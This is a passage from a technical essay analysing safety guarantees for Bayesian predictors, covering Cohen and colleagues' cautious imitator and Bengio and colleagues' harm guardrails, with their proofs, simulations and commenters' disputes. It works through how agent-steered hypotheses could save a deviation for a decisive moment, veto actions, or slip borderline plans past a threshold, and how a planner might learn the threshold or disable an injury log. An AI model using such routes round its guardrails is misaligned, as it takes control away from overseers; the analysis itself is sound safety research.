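Numerically, the bound is much weaker than that sounds. In a favourable case with two actions, m = 0.5 and α = 0.001, K is about 106,000 over 100 steps, so the inequality doesn't constrain q unless p is below e^−106,000. A simpler bound does better. Each step can at most double an action's probability, so q ≤ 2^100 · p, which constrains q once p is below about 10^−30. The theorem gives a tighter bound than this only in runs of more than about 360 billion steps.

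In a typical run, the damage should be far smaller than either bound allows. If the imitator asks 1% of the time at each of 100 steps, the probability of a bad event can grow by a factor of at most 1.01^100, or about 2.7. But Cohen and colleagues can limit the amount of asking only on average, and a rare event might coincide with an unusually long period of disagreement. Their guarantee is still an advance, because it holds without restarts, while earlier theory of imitation assumed that the learner could restart after a failure.

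Cohen and colleagues' limit on requests has the same form. The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step, over an endless run, has an expected value of at most s. The imitator may never stop asking, but it must ask less often over time. Since α has to be smaller than m, s grows at least as fast as 1/m⁴, so making the truth ten times less probable multiplies the limit by about 10,000. They call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved.

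Another simulation involves a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the agent includes each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. With three possible values for each of the 12 probabilities, there are 3^12, or 531,441, hypotheses. A client who has strong evidence that the recommendations no longer follow the right pattern leaves for good.

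In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, with α set to 10^−14, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Around 12,300 steps in each run required a recommendation, so the imitator made roughly 24 out of 25 recommendations without help. At step 1,000 of one run, hypotheses in the top set assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one combination of features. The true value was 0.22, and the imitator used the lowest estimate, 0.11.

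If the hypotheses started with equal weights, the proven limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50. The actual figure can evidently be far lower. But the simulation included no hypotheses steered by agents, and such agents might time their actions to raise the figure.

### A deviation saved for one query

A hypothesis loses mass relative to the true hypothesis only when it gives the observed action a lower probability than the true hypothesis does. An agent-steered hypothesis that matches the true one's predictions on 10,000 ordinary queries therefore loses no relative mass over those queries. The agent concentrates its influence in time by saving its single false answer for a decisive query, whereas sampling concentrates an agent's influence in the few draws that select its hypothesis.

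An imitator guaranteed to make very few errors can still be dangerous, because one of those errors could come at a very important moment (Demski, 2021, *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*). Even then, averaging over the posterior would limit the damage to the agent's posterior mass w.

When an embedded agent's hypothesis deviates from the others, the disagreement causes the imitator to ask for help. The imitator may go for years without asking and then ask at the step the agent was waiting for. The demonstrator then chooses the action, so the agent's only attempt fails, and its hypothesis loses all its mass if it had given that action probability 0. The remaining worry is that there may be a great many agents, each waiting for a different step.

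### One dissenter at every decision

Paul Christiano described the worst version of this problem in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. There are N equally probable hypotheses, one of them true, and N risky decisions. On one decision, every false hypothesis leads to the same catastrophic action, and only the true hypothesis leads to the safe one. On each of the other decisions, a different false hypothesis leads to an action other than the safe one, while all the remaining hypotheses lead to the safe action. Nobody knows in advance on which decision the false hypotheses all lead to catastrophe.

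At every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. The one that disagrees is usually wrong, but on the dangerous decision it is the only one that is right, so the imitator has to ask for help each time. A request eliminates one false hypothesis on an ordinary decision and all the remaining false ones on the dangerous decision. With N = 1,000, the imitator needs one request if the dangerous decision comes first, 999 if it comes last and about 500 on average. The number of requests grows in proportion to N, which is 1 divided by the prior probability of the true hypothesis.

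A better learning method wouldn't avoid this, because the evidence doesn't distinguish the decisions. Christiano thought the prior mass m of a correct hypothesis about a human was probably below 2^(−10^14), in which case making 1/m requests would be infeasible. The imitator would first have to gather enough evidence to make the correct hypothesis much more probable.

Cohen agreed that the cost could be no better than 1/m in this case, but called the case "pretty preposterous" as a picture of how learning begins. If the imitator first sees a paragraph that the demonstrator wrote, at least half of the false hypotheses that started out more probable than the truth will have predicted something else. Eliminating a million hypotheses takes only 20 requests if each request eliminates half of those remaining, but can take a million if each eliminates one. The paper suggests a practical version,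 in which the demonstrator makes all the choices for an initial period and the imitator then uses the resulting posterior as its prior.

The rapid phase ends when all the surviving hypotheses predict the demonstrator well but some are deliberately delaying their errors. Christiano argued that it must end this way if any of the hypotheses are competent agents, because a competent agent won't make mistakes during training. From then on, the number of requests for help depends on how much probability mass the agents have compared with the true hypothesis.

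### Errors and requests

The difference between halving the hypotheses and removing them one by one also appears in older results on prediction. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, study a predictor that uses the hypothesis giving the shortest combined description of itself and the data. This is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, and it selects the hypothesis with the largest posterior mass.

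The total error is the squared difference between each predicted probability and the true one, summed over an endless series of predictions. If the true hypothesis has prior mass m, the expected total is at most ln(1/m) for the weighted average and at most 1/m + ln(1/m) for the best of the MDL methods. At m = 0.001, these limits are about 6.9 and 1,007.

One of their examples shows that the larger limit isn't just a weakness of the proof. The true sequence is ones forever, and each of 999 false hypotheses predicts ones up to a different point and zeros from then on. If the hypotheses that switch earlier are very slightly more probable, a predictor that follows the most probable hypothesis is wrong 999 times in a row. The weighted average gives the wrong symbol a probability of 1/1,000 at the first step, 1/999 at the second and so on, and its total squared error is only about 1.3.

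Poland and Hutter also describe a milder case, in which a predictor has to learn that a coin is fair while many hypotheses say it is slightly biased. The total error can again be proportional to 1/m, but most of it consists of tiny errors spread over an enormous number of tosses, which they consider tolerable in practice. An agent would prefer the first pattern, with a few large errors at times it chooses.

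The imitator's limit on requests grows at least as fast as 1/m, so it looks more like the MDL result than the result for averages. The limit for averages grows more slowly, but it applies to log loss rather than requests for help. In Christiano's case with N = 1,000, if the dangerous decision comes first, the average gives the safe action a probability of 0.001 and the catastrophic one 0.999. As under the universal prior, one answer can account for all the log loss the guarantee allows, so the guarantee can hold even when the catastrophe happens. The imitator might ask a person hundreds of questions, but that is usually a much smaller loss.

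### Asking only when the lead is small

The imitator asks for help whenever any hypothesis in its top set disagrees with the others, even if that hypothesis has very little mass. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, proposed using an upper limit on the mass of the agent-steered hypotheses so that the imitator asks less often.

Kosoy's sketch covers two possible actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that predict one or the other with certainty. It requires a lower bound δ on the prior mass of the true hypothesis and an upper bound ε on the total prior mass of the agent-steered hypotheses. The learner first discards every hypothesis with prior mass below δ. At each step, let p0 be the total prior mass of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p1 the total for those that predict 1. The learner takes action 0 if p0 exceeds p1 by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts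 1. It takes action 1 in the reverse case, and otherwise asks for help.

Removing every agent-steered hypothesis could reduce the leading side's mass by at most ε. If the lead is larger than ε, the benign hypotheses alone would have led to the same action, and Kosoy assumes that following them is safe. If all the surviving hypotheses agree, the true one agrees with them. The agents may hold far more mass than the true hypothesis, but they can't cause an action that the benign hypotheses wouldn't have led to anyway.

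To count the requests, let p be the total surviving mass. The learner asks only if the two sides are within ε of each other, so neither has more than (p + ε)/2. The answer eliminates one side. The mass that remains is therefore at most (p + ε)/2, and each request at least halves the amount by which p exceeds ε. Starting from p = 1, it takes about log₂(1/ε) requests to bring the mass down to 2ε. After that, every request still eliminates at least one hypothesis, and each of these has a mass of at least δ. There can be at most 2ε/δ such requests. Leaving out the factor of 2, the total is about

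log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

The following figures keep δ at one in a billion.

| ε | ε/δ | Requests while the mass halves | Requests after that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−8 | 10 | 27 | 10 | 37 |
| 10^−3 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |

A demonstrator who answers one request a minute would need just over half an hour in the first case and almost two years of nonstop work in the second. The truth is equally improbable in both cases, so the number of requests depends on the ratio of ε to δ, not on δ alone.

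Real people don't always act the same way in the same situation, and an agent could exploit this by shifting probabilities slightly instead of predicting something clearly false. Christiano expected the second term to become roughly (ε/δ)² in that case, which would turn 10 requests into 100 and a million into a trillion. Cohen was less sure that the argument would still hold, because the sum of the errors can grow without limit even if the individual errors shrink towards zero.

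The rule assumes that any predictor using only benign hypotheses is safe. Kosoy found this plausible but wanted a formal justification. In a separate reply to Christiano, Kosoy described a different assumption as "cheating", namely that it is safe to follow any benign hypothesis at any step. A series of actions can be dangerous even if a benign hypothesis recommends each one, because the recommendations may come from different hypotheses. Kosoy suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy takes many bits to describe, even given a description of the demonstrator.

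### The dispute over ε/δ

Christiano gave significant probability to ε/δ being 2^100 or more. Answering 2^100 requests at one a minute would take the demonstrator about 10^24 years. Christiano argued that if the hypotheses are a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising for the true one to need 100 bits more than an effective one steered by an agent, a difference of one part in ten billion. A designer would have to know the relative lengths of the two very precisely to rule this out.

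A large ratio leads to many requests for help only if the mass is spread over many hypotheses. As Cohen pointed out, a single agent-steered hypothesis with a million times the truth's mass takes one request to stop, because it can deviate only once. Christiano replied that a 100-bit advantage allows about 2^100 separate hypotheses. These could be made by adding bits to the shortest one, either meaningless bits or bits that affect when the agent deviates.

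Cohen's best guess was that the agent-steered hypotheses are the longer ones. An agent has to work out what the demonstrator would do and then decide when to predict something else. The part that does the first step is a hypothesis in its own right, and Cohen expected it to be shorter than the whole. Christiano objected that a part of a program can be longer than the program, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Christiano added that if Cohen were right, a learner could follow the shortest hypothesis and would have no reason to ask for help. Cohen accepted this, and regarded the imitator as a precaution in case the guess was wrong.

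Demski doubts that anyone can currently show that agent-steered hypotheses need more bits. Inserting a short piece of code may be enough to make any hypothesis treacherous. The lengths would then be close, but that alone wouldn't produce a ratio of 2^100. If every agent-steered hypothesis were the true one with an agenda attached, the earlier argument about agendas of different lengths would put ε below δ. A very large ratio requires either agents that make their predictions another way, such as by simulating the demonstrator from another universe, or agendas attached to the many inaccurate hypotheses that further evidence would remove.

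This second possibility means that a small w doesn't guarantee a small ε/δ. Agent-steered hypotheses might have only 1% of the total mass, which averaging would handle well. But if the true hypothesis has a prior mass of one in a billion, because a huge number of other benign hypotheses are also plausible at first, ε/δ is still ten million. The agents' influence under averaging depends on their mass relative to all the benign hypotheses together, while the number of requests depends on their mass relative to the true hypothesis alone.

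Kosoy initially argued that ε/δ couldn't be very large in any world worth worrying about, but withdrew the argument after Christiano objected. Kosoy had reasoned that the ratio is moderate unless the laws of physics have an especially short description within a hypothesis about malicious simulators, in which case we are almost certainly living in such a simulation and have bigger problems than AI. But hypotheses about simulators can gain probability mass by explaining why the learner finds itself at a moment suited to an attack, as they can under the universal prior, even if nobody has reason to believe them.

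Kosoy then proposed a different prior to remove that advantage. It favours laws of the world that have short descriptions, and rules connecting the world to the learner's data that are easy to compute. It draws the connecting rule from large, randomly wired machines that can do only simple processing. Simulators would then gain little by making their data easy to locate, because every hypothesis would have ample room to specify where its data is. Christiano found the approach frightening because an attacker could exploit any flaw the designers overlooked. Kosoy replied that most flaws would favour particular kinds of universe, and that attackers from those universes would mostly target universes like their own, so they would gain little on the true hypothesis in ours.

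Cohen had another reason to expect few requests. Some moments are much better than others for a deviation, so many agents should choose the same moments, and a single request can eliminate all of them. To wear the demonstrator out, the agents would have to spread their deviations over many steps. Those that deviated first would be eliminated for the benefit of those that waited, and Cohen saw no reason for any agent to volunteer. One participant thought that capable agents might well solve this coordination problem. Another added that the agents' goals might be similar enough for one to prefer another's success to near-certain failure for all.

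Christiano tried to show that the agents would win even without coordinating. Suppose there are two billion of them and the demonstrator will answer only a billion requests. Then the chance of a request must be no more than one half at some of the two billion best opportunities, and a competent agent would choose one of those. Cohen answered that the imitator asks whenever a hypothesis in the top set deviates, rather than distributing a fixed number of requests, so an agent can succeed only if the designers later raise α. That is a fair description of the algorithm, but people who have just answered a billion requests might well decide to raise α.

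### Running one hypothesis or many

Even a moderate ratio is a problem for a system that can't keep many hypotheses. Christiano thought that searching for a good neural network resembles finding the single most probable hypothesis, and that efficient systems would probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Poland and Hutter make the same comparison. Training a network with a complexity penalty and then using only that network approximates MDL. To use Kosoy's rule, the designers might have to run roughly ε/δ networks, which multiplies the computation needed for each decision.

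Kosoy hoped that efficient methods could still consider several plausible hypotheses. An agent inside a hypothesis has to understand both its own world and the one it is attacking, so at least one efficient program can consider two worlds. Kosoy suggested, among other things, training a second model to support the opposite of each prediction and then comparing how easily the two models learned. Christiano thought the agent's task was easier because it needs only a short list of possibilities, while a safe learner must be sure that its list includes the truth.

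A commenter at first accused Cohen of assuming the difficulty away by treating a trained network as a perfect Bayesian. Others replied that the imitator describes the training process, which selects among hypotheses that may themselves contain agents. The commenter accepted the correction but still thought most of the danger came from the ways real training departs from Bayesian updating. This is a serious limitation, because the guarantee applies to agents that the posterior contains and does not cover a procedure that fails to find the true hypothesis.

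Demski describes a simpler version, the consensus algorithm, which keeps perhaps 100 hypotheses and answers only if they agree. The hypotheses could come from a Bayesian ranking or from 100 separate training runs. If at least one is benign and always at least as accurate as the rest, the malign ones can only agree with it or prevent an answer by disagreeing. But training and running 100 networks takes about 100 times as much compute as one, and the true hypothesis, or one equally good, has to survive every test.

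Demski explained how a benign hypothesis might fail to survive. Suppose no hypothesis has a person's character exactly right. A benign one is right about the person's opinions on flowers, and a malign one is right about their opinions on butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important for a few weeks, the benign hypothesis makes a run of errors and drops out of the top set. The malign hypotheses that remain can then agree on a false answer. The proof that the truth stays in the top set doesn't apply here, because it requires one hypothesis to have the correct probabilities throughout.

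Demski's most serious objection is that the agents can still choose when the system asks for help. For example, a self-driving car might hand control to its driver just before it has to swerve. Cohen replied that an imitator copies whatever the person would do in that situation. If the driver would crash after a sudden request, an accurate imitator would crash too, so the request makes nothing worse. Demski answered that someone who has been driving all along can avoid an accident that they couldn't avoid if interrupted halfway through a drink. Cohen suggested that the system could look a few steps ahead and alert the driver whenever it might need to ask, which would produce some false alarms. It could also ask at random once in every million steps, so that the agents could communicate less through a request. Demski still thought a sufficiently intelligent agent could exploit the request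 as an output, and neither had a proof.

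## A harm guardrail built on many hypotheses

A guardrail needs a predictor only to estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and it blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. Unlike the cautious imitator, which turns to a person when its hypotheses disagree, a guardrail can only allow or block. Below, "the planner" means the AI system that proposes actions, and "the agent" means the one inside an agent-steered hypothesis.

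### Lowering an estimate and raising it

As calculated earlier, an agent-steered hypothesis with a posterior mass of 0.01 can lower a benign estimate of 0.30 only to 0.297. But if the benign hypotheses put the risk of a disaster at one in a million and the agent's hypothesis puts it at 100%, the average rises to about 0.01, ten thousand times the benign estimate.

The agent can therefore get a plan past the guardrail only if the benign estimate is just above the threshold. With a threshold of C, the estimate must lie between C and C/(1 − w). If C is 0.05 and w is 0.01, the range is 0.05 to about 0.0505. If plans' risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, about one plan in 2,000 would fall in this range. The extra danger is also slight, since a 5.05% risk is hardly worse than the 5% that the designers accept.

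Blocking a plan takes much less mass. In the same example, the agent can block any plan with a benign estimate above about 0.04. If w is larger than C, it can block every plan, even one to which the benign hypotheses assign zero probability of harm. Designers who fear a catastrophe will probably choose a very low threshold, and the lower it is, the less mass an agent needs to block everything. With a threshold of one in a million, a mass of two in a million is enough.

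An agent can also do damage by blocking plans. It could stop an urgent evacuation, or block nineteen of twenty plans and so choose the twentieth. But that plan must still be safe enough, or very nearly so, according to the benign hypotheses.

An agent inside a hypothesis can't submit plans to the guardrail, so it depends on somebody else to submit borderline ones. Ordinary users will seldom do this by accident. But a planner that gains from taking risks has a reason to go as close to the threshold as it can, and if its training rewards it for getting plans approved, it may learn where the threshold is. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists among its open problems how to make sure that the planner hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

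The agent's difficulty in hiding danger also depends on comparing the estimate with a fixed threshold. The 2026 guardrail of Bengio and colleagues instead compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if the system withholds it. An agent can defeat this comparison by making withholding the answer look more harmful.

Suppose the benign hypotheses put the risk of disaster at one in a million if the system withholds an answer and one in a thousand if it releases it. Releasing the answer then multiplies the odds of disaster by about 1,000. Now suppose an agent with a posterior mass of 0.01 assigns disaster a probability of 1 if the system withholds the answer and 0 if it releases it. The average risk becomes about 0.01 for withholding and 0.00099 for releasing. Withholding now looks about ten times as dangerous as releasing, so the guardrail lets the answer through.

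Bengio and colleagues say their rule is meant for situations where withholding the answer is the conservative choice, but the agent's hypothesis can imply that it isn't. A second check that sets a fixed limit on the risk of releasing the answer would stop a small agent from hiding any risk well above that limit.

### When the truth has little mass

Averaging over the posterior limits the influence of a true hypothesis with little posterior mass, just as it limits that of an agent-steered one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates gives each member an equal vote, which works if most of them agree with the one who is right.

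Suppose the committee has 20 members. Nineteen assign a plan a risk of 0.001, and the correct one assigns it 0.9. The average is about 0.046, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 allows a plan that will probably end in disaster. A guardrail that used the highest estimate instead would never understate the risk, because the correct estimate is one of the twenty.

A posterior over all possible hypotheses will nearly always include a far-fetched one that predicts disaster, so a guardrail that blocks an action whenever any hypothesis predicts disaster would block nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for the most cautious hypothesis that is still plausible. They prove two results, which define "plausible" differently.

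The simpler result assumes that the data are i.i.d., meaning each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, like repeated rolls of one die. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior mass by the probability of harm under that hypothesis. It then takes the hypothesis with the largest product and uses its probability of harm as the estimate. Once there is enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

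The proof requires a countable collection of hypotheses, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The collection must include the true hypothesis with positive prior mass, and no two hypotheses may give the same distribution over observations. Under these conditions, the posterior mass of the true hypothesis approaches 1, so from some point on it has more mass than any other. If another hypothesis then has the largest product of posterior mass and harm probability, it must give a higher probability of harm than the true hypothesis does, because its mass is smaller.

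The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough. Its conditions also exclude the most worrying kind of agent, one whose hypothesis predicts every observation exactly as the true hypothesis does and differs only about a harm that the data don't record. No amount of data could separate those two hypotheses. The theorem does cover an agent that deviates on one observation in a million, but exposing that agent would typically take about a million observations.

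The other result drops both the i.i.d. assumption and the ban on duplicates. It uses the cautious imitator's top set, in which the cut-off α excludes hypotheses with too little mass compared with those ranked above them. The guardrail's risk estimate is the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis in this set. If the true hypothesis has prior mass m and α is less than δ · m, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is at least as high as the true risk at all times and for all actions. For m = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.00005.

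Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no plausible set. This bound is the largest product of mass and harm probability, divided by δ · m. With the same figures, dividing by δ · m multiplies the product by 20,000, so the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if the largest product is below one in 20,000. For this reason they recommend the plausible set, although it is much harder to compute than an average.

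A hypothesis that predicts harm may be so improbable that random draws rarely find it. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an essay from February 2024, Bengio suggests drawing hypotheses as if the harm had already happened. Suppose a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.001 gives a plan a 0.9 chance of causing harm, and all the others give it a 0.0001 chance. An ordinary draw picks that hypothesis one time in a thousand. But it contributes 0.0009 of the total probability of harm, which is about 0.001, so a draw that assumes harm picks it about nine times in ten.

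### Slot machines that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a problem small enough for exact calculation. A planner repeatedly chooses among ten slot machines and knows which of ten features each machine has. A hidden list determines which features pay, and a machine's average reward is the number of paying features it has. The planner starts by considering all 2^10, or 1,024, possible hidden lists equally likely.

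Each reward also includes random noise. If a single reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, which counts as a death. The limit is roughly the average reward one would expect from the best machine. The planner prefers machines with high expected rewards, so it tends to choose the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues intend this to resemble a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 turns and ends early if the guardrail rejects every machine.

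They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes.

| Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability under the true hidden list | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, but many at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Average over the posterior | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than with the true list |
| Highest value in the plausible set | Few deaths and little reward when α is near 0, frequent deaths when α is near 1 |
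| Value from the hypothesis with the largest product | Few deaths and little reward, much like the plausible set with a small α |

The first guardrail has the unfair advantage of access to the hidden list, yet it still allows many deaths at a threshold of 0.1. A 10% risk on each of 25 turns adds up to a 93% chance of dying. To keep the total below 5%, the threshold would have to be about 0.002 per turn. Bengio and colleagues (2026) suggest dividing a total risk budget among the separate decisions.

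At middling values of α, the plausible set performed about as well as the average, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes the reverse. This result probably overstates how well the average works, because the experimenters drew each hidden list from the same even distribution that the planner started with. The true hypothesis therefore had little probability only as often as the planner's own beliefs implied. The committee example shows what can go wrong when the prior is less well chosen.

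With a prior mass of 1/1,024 on the true list, the theorem guarantees that an α of 0.0001 avoids understating the risk at least 90% of the time. It guarantees nothing once α reaches 0.001. At larger values of α, the estimates in the experiment avoided understating the risk far more often than the theorem required, but mostly because they overstated the risk of fairly safe machines. When a machine's true risk was 0.5, a large α usually underestimated it.

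None of the 1,024 hypotheses contained an agent. The experiment shows how much reward is lost to caution when the false hypotheses are not deliberately misleading. An agent trying to increase that loss could make it larger.

### A veto at any mass

If a guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm in the plausible set, any agent in that set can block any action by giving it a high enough probability of harm, whether the agent's posterior mass is 0.001 or 0.9. Low estimates never reduce the maximum, so as long as the true hypothesis is in the set, agents with 99% of the mass can't get a plan through if its true risk is above the threshold. Under averaging, the same agents could assign zero risk to a plan with a true risk of 0.9 and lower the guardrail's estimate to 0.009.

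The rule based on the largest product also lets an agent with very little mass veto an action. If the true hypothesis has nearly all the mass and puts the risk of harm at one in a million, an agent with a mass of two in a million can produce the largest product by predicting that harm is certain, and the guardrail then uses a probability of 1. This may help explain why the rule was so cautious in the experiment, where any odd hypothesis could have had the same effect without an agent.

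The cut-off applies to each hypothesis's own mass, not to the agents' combined mass, and a hypothesis below it has no influence. Suppose α is 0.01, the true hypothesis has a mass of 0.005, and 199,000 agent-steered hypotheses share the other 0.995 equally. The true hypothesis ranks first, and each of the others drops out because it has only a thousandth of that mass. The guardrail then uses only the true hypothesis, even though agents have 99.5% of the total mass. If a single agent-steered hypothesis has the whole 0.995, it ranks first, the true hypothesis drops out, and the agent decides every estimate.

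Bengio argues in the same essay that wrongly including a hypothesis is tolerable because it can only make the system more cautious, whereas missing a plausible one could make it confidently wrong about danger. This is right as long as the extra hypotheses don't push the true one below the cut-off, which a false hypothesis with enough probability can do.

The true hypothesis can also drop out through bad luck and never return. The 2024 paper gives an example with two hypotheses, which we illustrate with our own numbers. The true hypothesis has a prior mass of 0.1 and gives the first observation a probability of 0.05, while the false one has a prior mass of 0.9 and predicts that observation with certainty. Both predict fair coin flips from then on. The first observation still occurs one time in twenty, and the mass of the true hypothesis then falls to about 0.0055. It stays there because both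 hypotheses give every later observation the same probability. With an α of 0.01, the guardrail would permanently exclude the true hypothesis.

An agent that uses its veto may not lose any posterior mass, as it would if it made the cautious imitator ask for help. Nobody finds out what a blocked action would have done, so the agent can block it again with the same false warning. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful.

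They suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, an idea from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter. That paper's AI system keeps enough of its most probable world models to cover a chosen share of its belief, such as 95%. It then picks the actions with the best worst-case outcome across those models, and sometimes defers to a mentor. If a mentor does what the guardrail blocked and no harm follows, that rules out any hypothesis that made harm certain.

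A careful agent wouldn't predict harm with certainty, though, because a probability of 0.06 is enough for a veto when the threshold is 0.05. Each harmless demonstration then reduces the agent's mass by only 6% relative to a hypothesis that predicted no harm, so it takes about 75 demonstrations to cut that mass to a hundredth of its starting value. The mentor would also have to be willing to demonstrate, all 75 times, something that the guardrail rates as too dangerous. People who lose patience with false alarms might raise α or the threshold instead, and then a dangerous plan could get through.

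The cautious rule is worth this drawback in some cases that averaging handles badly. Suppose a hospital's guardrail learns about harm from an incident log. One hypothesis is that "harm" means an injured patient, and another is that it means an injury recorded in the log. While the log works, both predict the same data, so their relative masses stay the same. The planner then proposes a change that would stop the log from recording injuries. The hypothesis about patients has a mass of 0.02 and gives the change a 0.9 probability of harm, while the other gives it zero. The average is 0.018, so a guardrail that averages, with a threshold of 0.05, would allow the change. A cautious guardrail with a small enough α keeps both hypotheses and blocks it.

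Bengio and colleagues point out that this works for the first attempt at tampering. If an attempt succeeds, the false records will fit the second hypothesis better than the first, which will then lose posterior mass, perhaps a great deal.

### Penalising length more steeply

A designer who doesn't want agents to have vetoes could keep averaging over the posterior and try to reduce the agents' weight with the steeper length penalty that *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* considers. If adding a goal lengthens a hypothesis by only one bit, the usual penalty gives each agent-steered version half the weight of its benign original, far more than the share of about 10^−10 that the essay treats as acceptable.

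The table shows how a steeper penalty affects the agents and how it affects a question that should be a toss-up, whether a plan is safe. Three programs fit the data equally well. One implies that the plan is safe, and the other two, each one bit longer, imply that it will cause harm.

| Each extra bit divides the weight by | Agent's weight relative to the benign original | Estimated risk of the plan |
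|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 33% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 20% |
| 10^10 | 1 in 10 billion | 2 in 10 billion |

The steeper penalty does what the proposal intends, even allowing for the objection that longer agendas are more numerous. Normally each bit halves the weight, so the 1,024 possible ten-bit agendas together weigh as much as the theory they are attached to. If each bit divides the weight by 4 instead, each agenda has about a millionth of the theory's weight, and all 1,024 together have about a thousandth.

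But the penalty applies equally to bits that describe a goal and bits that describe a danger. In the last row, the guardrail treats a fifty-fifty risk as practically impossible, even though no agent is involved. The penalty also puts an accurate theory at a large disadvantage if it is slightly longer than a false one. A difference of three bits normally takes three bits of evidence to overcome, for example three observations that are each twice as likely under the true theory as under its rival. If each extra bit instead divides a theory's prior weight by 10^10, it takes about 100 such observations. According to the essay, a dataset with just enough information to identify the right hypothesis may no longer be enough if the penalty is steeper.

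The proposal backfires if the agent-steered hypotheses are the shorter ones. Suppose again that the agent-steered hypothesis has a mass of 0.02 and the 98 benign ones have 0.01 each, this time because the agent's hypothesis is one bit shorter. Dividing by 4 per bit instead of 2 squares the masses, before they are rescaled to add up to 1. The agent's share grows from 2% to about 4%. With the tenth power, which means dividing by 1,024 per bit, its share is 91%, so the guardrail follows nearly a single hypothesis instead of an average over many.

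*Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* traces these problems to the fact that many programs can express the same idea. A law of physics, for example, has many equivalent forms in different coordinate systems. Under the usual rule, their weights add up to a fair total, even if each form is long. A steeper penalty on length favours whichever form happens to be shortest in the chosen programming language. Results then depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether to count two programs that differ in one irrelevant bit as one program or two. Switching languages normally changes a program's length by no more than a fixed number of bits, but if each bit divided a program's weight by 10^10, an extra 100 bits would reduce the weight as much as 3,300 bits do under the usual rule.

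The essay argues that the predictor would not lose knowledge by choosing between two hypotheses that are each expert in a different subject. With unlimited computing power, the predictor can also consider a program that contains both experts and selects the right one for each question. That program would eventually be preferred, provided the predictor made enough errors in training for the evidence to favour it. This doesn't help a guardrail with a danger that never came up in training, where a single important mistake can be enough for the guardrail to fail.

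Combining the two approaches would be worse than using either alone. If each extra bit of length divides a hypothesis's weight by 10^10 and α is 10^−9, the plausible set excludes any hypothesis that is even one bit longer than the shortest one and fits the data no better. This would remove the dissenting hypotheses that the cautious rule was designed to take into account.

### Whether the truth is among the hypotheses

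The 2024 bounds require the collection to include the true hypothesis with positive prior mass, a condition called realizability. An online critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, accepts the proofs but argues that this condition makes the guarantee circular. Checking it requires verifying that the hypotheses include a correct model of the world, at least in every respect that matters for harm. The critique regards this as the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. It adds that if the condition fails, the bound gives no guarantee, not even an approximate one.

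In the 2024 paper's example of what can go wrong, a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses with any mass are two coins with equal and opposite biases. If one gives heads a probability of 0.75 and the other 0.25, each head triples the odds in favor of the first and each tail divides them by three. Five more heads than tails give odds of 243 to 1 for the first, and five more tails than heads give the same odds for the second. Both will happen infinitely often, so with an α of 0.01, the guardrail would keep dropping one of the two wrong hypotheses and then the other.

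The critique understates the fallback available for i.i.d. data. Bengio and colleagues note that if the truth is missing from the set of hypotheses, the posterior generally concentrates on the hypotheses closest to it, and their result about which hypothesis dominates can be restated for those. But "closest" means best at predicting the observations, and the hypothesis that predicts ordinary data best might still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

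In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues don't mention the critique, but they defend the same condition. They allow hypotheses of any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which should be enough to express every known scientific model. There are only countably many finite texts, so this also answers the critique's objection that the proofs need a countable collection. The critique's remaining objection is that harm has to be a well-defined yes-or-no event. Bengio and colleagues have people describe the harm in words and spread the posterior over the possible meanings, so that a plausible dangerous reading raises the estimate. They leave open how to choose the right description, which they call a very difficult question.

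If some program describes the world correctly, a prior over all programs includes it. We can know this without identifying that program, so the charge of circularity seems too strong for a prior this broad.

The remaining difficulty is that m, the prior mass of the true theory, can be tiny. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, m is about 10^−301, and α would have to be below 10^−303 for a 1% chance of failure. A cut-off that small would admit an enormous number of theories, and some of them would almost certainly predict harm from any useful action. The guardrail would therefore block nearly everything, even though the theorem would still hold.

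Data can help if the designers use the posterior after training as the prior, as with the imitator. If the true theory has a mass of 0.1 by then, an α just below 0.001 is enough for the same 1% chance of failure. But the critique's objection is strong here, because the designers would need to know that the true theory has that much mass without knowing which theory it is. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid needing one complete and correct theory by using partial explanations, much as people imagine what could go wrong without modelling the whole world. They list this as an open problem, along with bounding how much the guardrail overstates harm.

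## An agent optimized against an averaged predictor

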